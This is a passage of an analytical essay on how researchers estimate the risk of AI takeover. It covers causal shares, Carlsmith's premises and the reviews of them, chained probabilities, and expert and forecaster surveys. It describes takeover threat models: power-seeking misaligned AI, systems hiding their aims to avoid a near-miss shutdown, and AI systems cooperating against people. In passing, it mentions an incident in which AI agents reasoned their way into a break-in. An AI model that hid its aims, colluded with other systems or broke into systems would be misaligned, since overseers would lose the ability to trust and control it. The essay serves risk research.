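Epidemiologists know this problem well. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) describes an outcome as the result of a complete "pie" of causes, in which every slice is necessary. A lamp shines because it has a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of them is missing, the lamp stays dark, so each is 100 percent responsible for the light, and together they make 500 percent. Kauk asked the models to name the most causative cause, but *The causal pie model*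 says that "There is no such thing as 'most causative cause'."

Partial measures work in a similar way. In the example with misalignment and a race, halving the probability of either one reduces the risk from 30 to 15 percent. Halving both reduces it to 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5 percent. The second measure reduces the risk by only half as much as it would have alone, because the first has already prevented some of the same takeovers.

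Real takeovers could happen in more than one way, so the causes would not overlap completely. Imagine 100 futures, 30 of which end in a takeover:

| What led to the takeover | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI that developers could have repaired without a race | 18 |
| Misaligned AI that even a careful monopoly could not have repaired | 6 |
| A race in which companies with aligned AI left humans with no power | 3 |
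| A dictator whose AI systems enforced his orders after his death | 3 |

Solving alignment would prevent the first two kinds of takeover, which account for 24 of the 30, or 80 percent. Ending the race would prevent the first and third kinds, which account for 21, or 70 percent. Stopping the dictator would prevent 3, or 10 percent. These percentages add up to 160 because some takeovers could be prevented in more than one way.

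Now suppose that a researcher has to name one primary cause for each takeover. If she names misalignment in the 18 cases where misalignment and the race were both necessary, she will attribute 80 percent of takeovers to misalignment, 10 percent to competition and 10 percent to malice. These figures are fairly similar to the models' answers in Kauk's study. A colleague who names competition in those 18 cases will report 20, 70 and 10 percent, even though the two agree about what happens in all 100 futures. If a government took the first researcher's 10 percent for competition as the share of takeovers that ending the race would prevent, it would underestimate that share by a factor of seven.

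Shares can add up to 100 percent if each combination of causes gets its own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* presents a method of this kind for diseases. In the example, the combination of misalignment and a race would get 60 percent, misalignment alone 20 percent, the race alone 10 percent, and malice 10 percent. These shares describe the example accurately, but no calculation could divide the 60 percent between misalignment and the race.

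People can overlook a cause because it is always present. The disease phenylketonuria causes severe mental disability in people with a certain mutation if their food contains a certain amino acid. Doctors treat it by changing the diet, but it can look purely genetic because almost everybody's food contains the amino acid, so whether a person gets the disease depends on their genes. Similarly, if a forecaster can't imagine a future without a race, whether a takeover happens will seem to depend only on whether the AI is misaligned. She may then call misalignment the cause even if an agreement to slow down would be the easier remedy.

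### Where malice ends

The share of risk assigned to human malice also depends on how researchers distinguish malice from recklessness. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit. A chief executive who takes that risk hopes that all will go well, so he isn't a villain in the usual sense, but "accident" sounds too innocent for a disaster he knew might happen. Krueger feared that the word would relieve developers of responsibility.

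Some of his readers answered that people are often blamed for accidents, and that it is still useful to distinguish an AI system that does what its developers wanted from one that doesn't. That distinction is useful to engineers, who need to know whether better alignment would have helped, but less useful to regulators, because a law that deters reckless executives might prevent both kinds of disaster. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly treats structural risks as overlapping with both accidents and misuse, because bad incentives can make careless or harmful behaviour more likely.

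Even if malice accounts for only a small share of the risk, that alone is not a reason to ignore it, because a neglected cause may take little effort to reduce. Respondents to a survey at a 2026 summit favoured more work on human takeover.

### Asking what would have prevented it

In 2021, Rob Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* quotes the first, which asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The second named a cause rather than a missing remedy, asking how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them had intended.

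One technical safety researcher answered 30 percent to the first question and 50 percent to the second. Those answers would be consistent if she expected some misaligned systems to cause a disaster however much research was done, for example because companies in a hurry would not use the results. Someone who saw only her 50 percent might conclude that research could remove all of that risk, when she thought it could remove little more than half. Another respondent answered 68 and 63 percent and explained that the first figure included failures to apply the research, so questions about prevention need careful wording too.

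Researchers also need to name a measure that somebody could take, such as a treaty limiting the sale of AI chips, rather than a goal like "ending the race". The treaty might affect more than the cause it was meant to remove. If it left a single government in charge of all advanced AI, it could prevent many takeovers by misaligned systems but also make a human coup easier. Estimating the risk with and without the treaty would account for both effects, which a list of causes would leave out.

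For the foundation deciding what to fund, "What would have prevented it?" is therefore the better question. The answers still won't add up to 100 percent, but that doesn't matter because the foundation wants to know how much each measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. The Delphi study came closest to this by comparing two scenarios, though its mitigations were too vague to fund. Greenblatt's separate risk figures for different levels of political will are also more useful to a decision-maker than a list of causes.

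Asking about causes can still show people which warning signs to look for and how much they have yet to explain. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how medical researchers sometimes use shares in this way without planning any treatment. If the major known risk factors account for about 25 percent of breast cancer, for example, most of the disease remains to be understood. In the 2020 survey, "something else" had the highest median of any option, and most of the scenarios that researchers described under it had never been published.

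## Can the probability be built up step by step?

Greenblatt put one number on the whole event. A researcher can instead list the conditions that a takeover requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. With three conditions, A, B and C, the rule is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. If the third step is "humans fail to regain control", the forecaster has to imagine a world in which dangerous AI systems already exist and have escaped their developers' control, even if she thinks that world is unlikely. The method's main attraction is that two people who disagree about the total can find out which step they disagree about.

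### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) divided the risk by 2070 into six premises. They concern what he called APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

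| Premise, supposing the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
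| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises together describe a takeover, so the estimated probability of a takeover is 5.4 percent. The sixth accounts for the possibility that AI systems in control of the world would use that control for something worthwhile.

Carlsmith was least sure about the third premise. He expected it to be hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve that. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and that damage on this scale is much less severe than humans losing control. Governments might act after a disaster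 of that size, though he thought the outlook would already be dire.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent. Adding just eight percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would be enough to raise the total from 5.1 percent to 10.3 percent. The next table shows how the total changes when the probability of one premise moves by ten points and the others stay the same.

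| Premise | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. Incentives (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Serious damage (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe (95%) | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six together | 1.6% | 12.7% |

A ten-point change matters most for the smallest factors, because going from 40 to 50 percent multiplies the total by 1.25, while going from 80 to 90 multiplies it by only 1.125. No single change is dramatic, but when all six factors move in the same direction, the highest total is nearly eight times the lowest. Yet few people could explain why they chose 65 percent over 75 for questions like these. Carlsmith found that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which arguments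 he had in mind. When he entered his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises, he got about 0.1 and 40 percent.

A single total also hides how unevenly the risk may be spread. Suppose that each of his two 40 percent figures is the average of two equally likely values, 10 and 70 percent, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard, and so may recovery from a disaster. If the two questions are independent, there are four equally likely combinations. The risk is 15.7 percent if both turn out badly, 2.2 percent in each of the two combinations where only one does, and 0.3 percent if neither does. The average is still 5.1 percent, but in three of the four cases the risk is less than half of that, and the remaining case accounts for over three quarters of the total risk. Someone who gives a total of 5 percent may therefore believe that the true risk is probably much lower, with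 a smaller chance that it is much higher.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve allowed it to publish their answers, which range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The median is just under 3 percent. The average is about 17 percent, most of which comes from two very high answers.

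Comparing a low estimate with a high one premise by premise shows where the gap comes from. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, arrived at 0.4 percent. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arrived at 30 percent, or 35 to 40 percent if he included all existential catastrophes involving AI.

| Premise | Garfinkel | Lifland | Ratio |
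|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 30% | 65% | 2.2 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 4. Serious damage | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Total | 0.4% | 30% | 74 |

The difficulty of alignment contributes a factor of five, more than any other premise. Whether humans could recover comes next, then whether the technology would arrive in time, while incentives contribute very little. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he was skeptical of the comparison between training an AI and human evolution.

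The lowest total, 0.00002 percent, comes from the philosopher David Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report and depends almost entirely on two answers. He gave the third premise a probability of 0.1 percent and the fifth 0.5 percent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for both and kept his other answers, his total would have been 0.7 percent, more than 30,000 times higher. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges several mathematical arguments that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. But a probability of one in a thousand requires very strong evidence, and finding flaws in the arguments for a claim doesn't usually provide it. Someone can reject every existing proof that AI systems will seek power and still think there is a fair chance that they will.

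Similar totals can also come from opposite opinions. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated about 2 percent. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070, but expected grave consequences if misaligned ones came into use. The engineer put the chance of feasibility at 90 percent, but expected early warnings to prevent serious damage. If both learned that somebody had built an APS system and changed none of their other estimates, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 percent and the engineer's to only 2.5 percent.

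That example is less hypothetical than it was in 2021. Greenblatt's median date for AI that beats every human at every job is around 2033, 37 years before Carlsmith's deadline, and anyone who shares it should put the first premise close to 100 percent. But earlier dates alone don't explain the gap between Carlsmith's original estimate and Greenblatt's. Even if the first two premises were certain, Carlsmith's answers for the other four would multiply to only 9.9 percent. Those four would have to average about 77 percent each to reach Greenblatt's 35 percent, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after the technology exists.

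### Would rival AI systems keep each other in check?

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) put the risk at 0.5 percent, or 1.3 percent if he adopted Carlsmith's dates. His main objection was that a misaligned AI system would have rivals. He sees human society as badly behaved agents that restrain each other through competition. His example is China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and aims he considers alarming, yet has not taken over the world.

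A power-seeking AI would have to overcome other AI systems that defend computer networks and run armies. If it started causing havoc, a navy could intercept shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy its data centres. Aschenbrenner found it hard to believe that many different systems would all fail in the same way and cooperate, particularly since American and Chinese military systems would be built to fight each other. He therefore lowered the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 20 percent. He also lowered the probability of the sixth from 95 to 50 percent, partly because he thought people would only let an AI take over if its aims were nearly right. He didn't think an AI that pursued real economic growth but neglected opera, for instance, would be much worse than present-day society.

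Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner with a comparison to chimpanzees. No single human rules the world, and human institutions compete fiercely, but chimpanzees still have no power. He imagined powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be so evenly matched that none could dominate the others, while humans could no longer compete with any of them. Such competition protects humans only if they, or AI systems they can trust, are among the serious competitors.

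He also saw an obvious reason why different systems might fail together, even without conspiring. If nobody has discovered how to align an APS system, every company and army that builds one will build a misaligned one. Commanders could order one such system to fight another, but they would need to control it, and they would have to give it more resources and freedom to help it win.

These replies show that rivalry between AI systems doesn't guarantee safety, but Aschenbrenner could still be right that it would help. Carlsmith agreed that complicated bargaining between humans and many AI systems was less frightening than a united front against humanity. Rivals might expose or block an early attempt to seize power and give people time to respond. The cooperation in the Hugging Face attack was mostly among copies of one model, so it is weak evidence of how systems would behave if hostile states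 had built them to oppose each other.

### An estimate of 2.6 percent and a claim of near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the title is literally true of superintelligence. They begin by pointing out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that training likewise rewards an AI for its behaviour without determining what it wants. An AI that learned to paint a barn red might care about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Each would produce a red barn, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a system powerful enough to remake the world.

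For almost any such aim, people would be an obstacle, since they use resources and might interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose a conflict with the AI as surely as a person loses to a strong chess program, probably to technology that nobody had thought possible. They also think that methods developers had practised successfully on weaker systems might fail on the first system capable of killing everyone, and that there would be no second attempt. They therefore want a worldwide ban.

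A blogger who reviewed the book agreed that the danger was serious but put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 percent. The blogger got this figure by multiplying five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them well enough | 30% |
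| More sophisticated methods also fail | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The blogger is optimistic about training because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They can test a model in many unusual situations and penalise any attempt to gain power. As for near misses, the Chernobyl accident led to the closure of nuclear plants, and an AI that seized a city would presumably cause far more alarm. The last factor is below 100 percent because intelligence may not be enough to take over. John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have conquered the world from a computer terminal, and an AI might need experiments that it couldn't conduct in secret. The blogger first gave this factor 70 percent but raised it after learning that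 an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer.

The third factor looks too low. It applies only to futures in which ordinary training has already failed, often because alignment is hard or because AI systems hide their aims. Better methods would then be less likely to work too. If they failed 60 percent of the time instead of 30, the total would double to 5.2 percent. Systems that hid their aims would also be less likely to reveal them in a near miss. If the chance that no near miss stopped them were also raised, to 70 percent, the total would be 9.1 percent. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after the review, was far too small to test whether a real near miss would lead to a shutdown. But it weakens the blogger's argument that models' visible reasoning looks benign, since many of the agents reasoned their way into a break-in.

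Yudkowsky and Soares have a different problem, because someone who accepted these five steps would need to give them an average of 99 percent each to be 95 percent sure of the outcome. If they gave any one step 80 percent, the total could not exceed 80 percent. The blogger complains that the book often uses a parable where it needs an argument, and an analogy with evolution or chess can hardly justify 99 percent confidence about how training works.

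A defender of the book could reply that the steps aren't separate. If no method can control a mind much cleverer than its makers, ordinary training and sophisticated methods will both fail, and the AI will avoid revealing itself in a near miss. That one claim, if true, would settle three of the five factors. Someone almost sure of it could be almost sure of disaster, provided that somebody built the AI and it was powerful enough. This reply explains how near certainty could be consistent, but it makes the conclusion depend on a claim that nobody has been able to test.

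### Do long chains force low answers?

Such calculations risk what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a writer divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability because very high ones feel overconfident, and ends up with a tiny probability for the whole event. Soares raised this objection to Carlsmith's six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who assigns 50 percent to every uncertain step will get 12.5 percent after three such steps and about 1.6 percent after six, whatever the subject.

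There is also a subtler mistake, which is to forget that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Disaster requires three failures. In a competent world each has a 10 percent chance, and in an incompetent one each has a 90 percent chance. Before anything happens, each failure has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

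0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

or 36.5 percent. The first failure is strong evidence that the world is incompetent, so the second has a probability of 82 percent and the third 89 percent. A forecaster who kept writing 50 percent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost three. Carlsmith named general incompetence as one of several things that could link his premises in this way, along with very rapid progress in AI.

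He had anticipated the objection and included a version with only three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65 percent), that aligning them is much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones (35 percent), and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humans (20 percent). The product is again about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he already knew the answer he had reached with six premises, as he more or less acknowledged. But Soares gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, so the number of premises can't explain the gap between the two estimates.

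Much of the difference between Soares and Carlsmith comes from their opinions of the people in charge. Soares could imagine a company discovering that its AI was drawing up plans to kill everyone, and retraining it until the plans no longer appeared. Carlsmith thought that executives who saw such plans would react with much more alarm. He also expected years of useful alignment work on increasingly capable systems, while Soares expected a short, chaotic scramble.

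Soares also argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If humanity needs three things to go right and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of survival is 12.5 percent and the risk of disaster is 87.5 percent. A forecaster who habitually gives each step 50 percent will therefore arrive at a low risk or a high one, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

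Lifland gave a more concrete reason to start from survival. He argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when safety requires a stable situation in which no developer will release such a system. If ten developers each independently had a 90 percent chance of avoiding a dangerous release, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. He compared aiming for stability to playing a board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. Carlsmith replied that a good future depends on much besides power-seeking AI, including what humans do with systems that obey them, so starting from success would have made his task far larger.

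Multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps can mislead if some of the steps aren't necessary. If they all are, a tiny product can be correct, as with the chance of both winning the lottery and being struck by lightning. Carlsmith doubted that all of the conditions Soares listed for survival were necessary, since a mediocre research community might still solve alignment if it turned out to be easy. Carlsmith's own premises have the same weakness. For example, a company could release a dangerous system by accident, even if the system didn't look attractive to use. He therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, made a much larger allowance. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent.

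Splitting an event into steps can also correct an overestimate. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's draft, one participant said that good forecasters often do this because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For example, a border clash makes war seem likely until somebody asks what else would have to happen first. However, the participant's longest chain had only four steps and concerned questions that were soon answered, so forecasters could learn whether their method worked. A sensible precaution is to estimate both disaster and survival step by step, then look for the reason if the two probabilities don't add up to 100 percent. An argument can usually be split in more than one way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, covers much the same argument as Carlsmith's draft but adds a separate claim that AI systems will know whether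 they are in training.

### What premises about AI agents leave out

Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk* compares developing advanced AI to building "something akin to a second advanced species". His premises fit that picture, in which AI systems have their own aims and seek power. They also cover a takeover by many competing systems, because they don't require one system to dominate the others, but they cover structural causes less well.

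None of the premises is about competition, but competition affects several of them. Rushed developers are more likely to find a misaligned system attractive and to release it despite the risk. A reader can estimate the effect by doing the calculation twice, once with a race between developers and once without. For example, if ending the race reduced the third premise from 40 to 30 percent and the fourth from 65 to 45 percent, the total would fall from 5.1 to 2.7 percent, so the race would be responsible for almost half the risk.

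The chain can't cover gradual disempowerment in the same way. In that scenario, people may lose control to AI systems that do exactly what their users ask, so the third premise is false and the scenario adds nothing to the total. With Carlsmith's figures, there is a 31 percent chance (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6) that APS systems are feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, and alignment is not the obstacle he describes. If a tenth of those futures ended in gradual disempowerment (an invented figure), the probability of a takeover would rise from 5.4 to 8.5 percent. Ben Levinstein, one of the reviewers, wanted more attention to a related possibility, that people would voluntarily hand power to AI systems.

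Carlsmith deliberately excluded cases in which AI gives power to the wrong humans, or in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. The blogger's 2.6 percent is similarly limited to misaligned AI. In the same review, the blogger gives about an 8 percent chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, but does not break that figure into steps.

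## What do surveys and forecasting panels find, and why do groups differ?

Open Philanthropy chose the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Surveys and forecasting panels reach far more people, including many who have hardly thought about AI risk. The median answers in these surveys and panels range from well below 1 percent to 60 percent or more.

The questions in these studies were about human extinction, disempowerment as bad as extinction, or the death of a tenth of humanity, and none were about an AI takeover by 2040. Most set the deadline at 2100 or gave none. Groups may give different answers because the questions differed or because the organisers recruited different kinds of people. Only differences that these two factors don't explain show a real disagreement about AI.

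### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading conferences or journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results, including the median of 5 percent and the mean of 16.2 percent that Kauk compared with the language models' answers. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

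These researchers expected powerful AI later than Greenblatt does. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The median researcher gave about an even chance that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate was only a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years.

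The survey also asked which traits the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits that the median researcher thought less likely than not. When asked about eleven worrying scenarios, researchers were most concerned about false information. AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing people's role in decisions ranked second to last. These answers are more relevant to a takeover by 2040 than those to the extinction question, and they suggest that few AI researchers in 2023 considered a takeover likely.

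AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median for extinction or severe disempowerment was now 10 percent and the mean 18 percent, according to the Czech Smartmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter 25 percent or more. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair regarding the size of the risk, but about three quarters of the researchers put it at 1 percent or more.

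The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent may reflect a much smaller change in concern. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent for a long time and then jump to 10. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents to the main question had already given 10 percent or more. If another 4 in 100 had moved from 5 to 10 percent, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. The mean actually rose by more than that, but still modestly, from 16.2 to 18 percent. The answers were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't show how the incidents of summer 2026 affected researchers' opinions.

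### Safety specialists

People who work on the risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine gave 70 percent or more.

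The question did not mention AI, so an extinction caused by nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count. The attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment was quite possible, and that it might not make the future bad. AI takeover probably accounts for some of the 25 percent, but nobody can tell how much.

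The attendees' median date for AGI, which they defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people, was 2033. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats every human at every job was the same year. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so different dates explain only a little of the disagreement within the group.

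Some employees of AI companies have also given figures in public. The non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. Smartmania notes that Palisade found these people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to judge what a typical employee believes.

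### Forecasters

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on settled questions, give the lowest estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. Participants deliberated in four stages, according to a description by Hadshar and the institute. The institute rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

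Grace and colleagues report that, on one question, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent among people who study existential risk in general. The expert groups were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49 to 10 percent. Individual forecasts varied far more than the group medians. Even without seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

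The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. It also asked for the probability under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the medians. Those for the two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and those without a scenario come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article.

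| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is faster than Greenblatt's median forecast, yet the median expert gave only a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. A takeover is a different event, since it might kill nobody. But if these experts thought a takeover by 2040 was as likely as Greenblatt does, most of them would have to believe that it would usually leave at least 90 percent of people alive. It seems more likely that they disagree with him about what happens once the technology exists, as Carlsmith did.

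The superforecasters consider harm from AI more likely than the experts do, but are less inclined to think it will grow into a catastrophe. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public. Most forecasters thought such an event would come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, while fewer pointed to people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

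In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill at least 10 percent of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first, an argument that resembles Patel's objection to Greenblatt. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

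### Who answers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent. When Grace (2024) presented the results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risk and may not have opened the survey. If so, the people who replied would be more worried than the field as a whole.

A fairly small difference in willingness to reply could have changed the median. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. Suppose that only half of all AI researchers think so, and that 17.4 percent of this half replied but only 12.6 percent of the other half. The overall response rate would be 15 percent, and the worried half would supply

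17.4 / (17.4 + 12.6) = 58 percent

of the answers, exactly as in the survey. A somewhat larger difference would mean that the true median is below 5 percent. But it would take a much larger one to make concern rare. If only a quarter of researchers gave the risk at least 5 percent, they would have to be about four times as likely to reply as everyone else.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes such a large difference look unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to take part. Around 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people left when the questions turned to extinction. Only about 10 percent of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had thought little or very little about it, the median estimate of the risk of extinction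 or disempowerment was also 5 percent.

Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher risk estimates than average. Neither group's lower response rate changes the result much. The successor survey is more exposed to bias of this kind because only about a tenth of the people it contacted replied.

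Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results would still depend on who had chosen to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since pessimists are less likely to enter it. This could raise estimates of takeover risk, because people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to fear it, or lower them, because people who feared AI might have chosen a different career.

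Selection matters much more at the summit, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom devote their careers to it. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, recommended memos by the most prominent supporters of those ideas, and then polled the guests. He guessed that these ideas represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that the guests shared a broad outlook, but thought many had formed their opinions beforehand and had probably answered before reading the memos.

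Another commenter listed several camps that he considered separate from the one at the summit. They included academic machine learning researchers, who might have lowered the median, but also campaigners for a pause and the circle around Yudkowsky, who would probably have raised it. An attendee replied that about half of these camps were reasonably well represented. The summit's 25 percent is therefore much higher than one would expect from AI researchers in general, but a broader sample of safety specialists could give a higher or lower figure.

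### What the wording changes

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned people different versions of the extinction question, so the results show how much wording matters when respondents are otherwise alike. The first three rows of the table come from separate groups, and the last row comes from a question that everybody received.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
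|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effects of AI that outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The first two rows are inconsistent if treated as the opinion of a single group. Any catastrophe that results from an inability to control AI is also one that AI advances caused, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet it received a higher median and mean, probably because the second question describes how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to imagine. The same effect may raise the answers to any question that mentions a takeover.

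The mean for the last question was only 9 percent, little more than half of the mean in the first row, although this question should have produced the highest figures. Respondents were asked to assume that AI better than humans at every task would exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction. But they had to divide 100 percent between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they had to consider the good ones too. When people are asked only about disaster, they may forget how much probability they would give to other outcomes.

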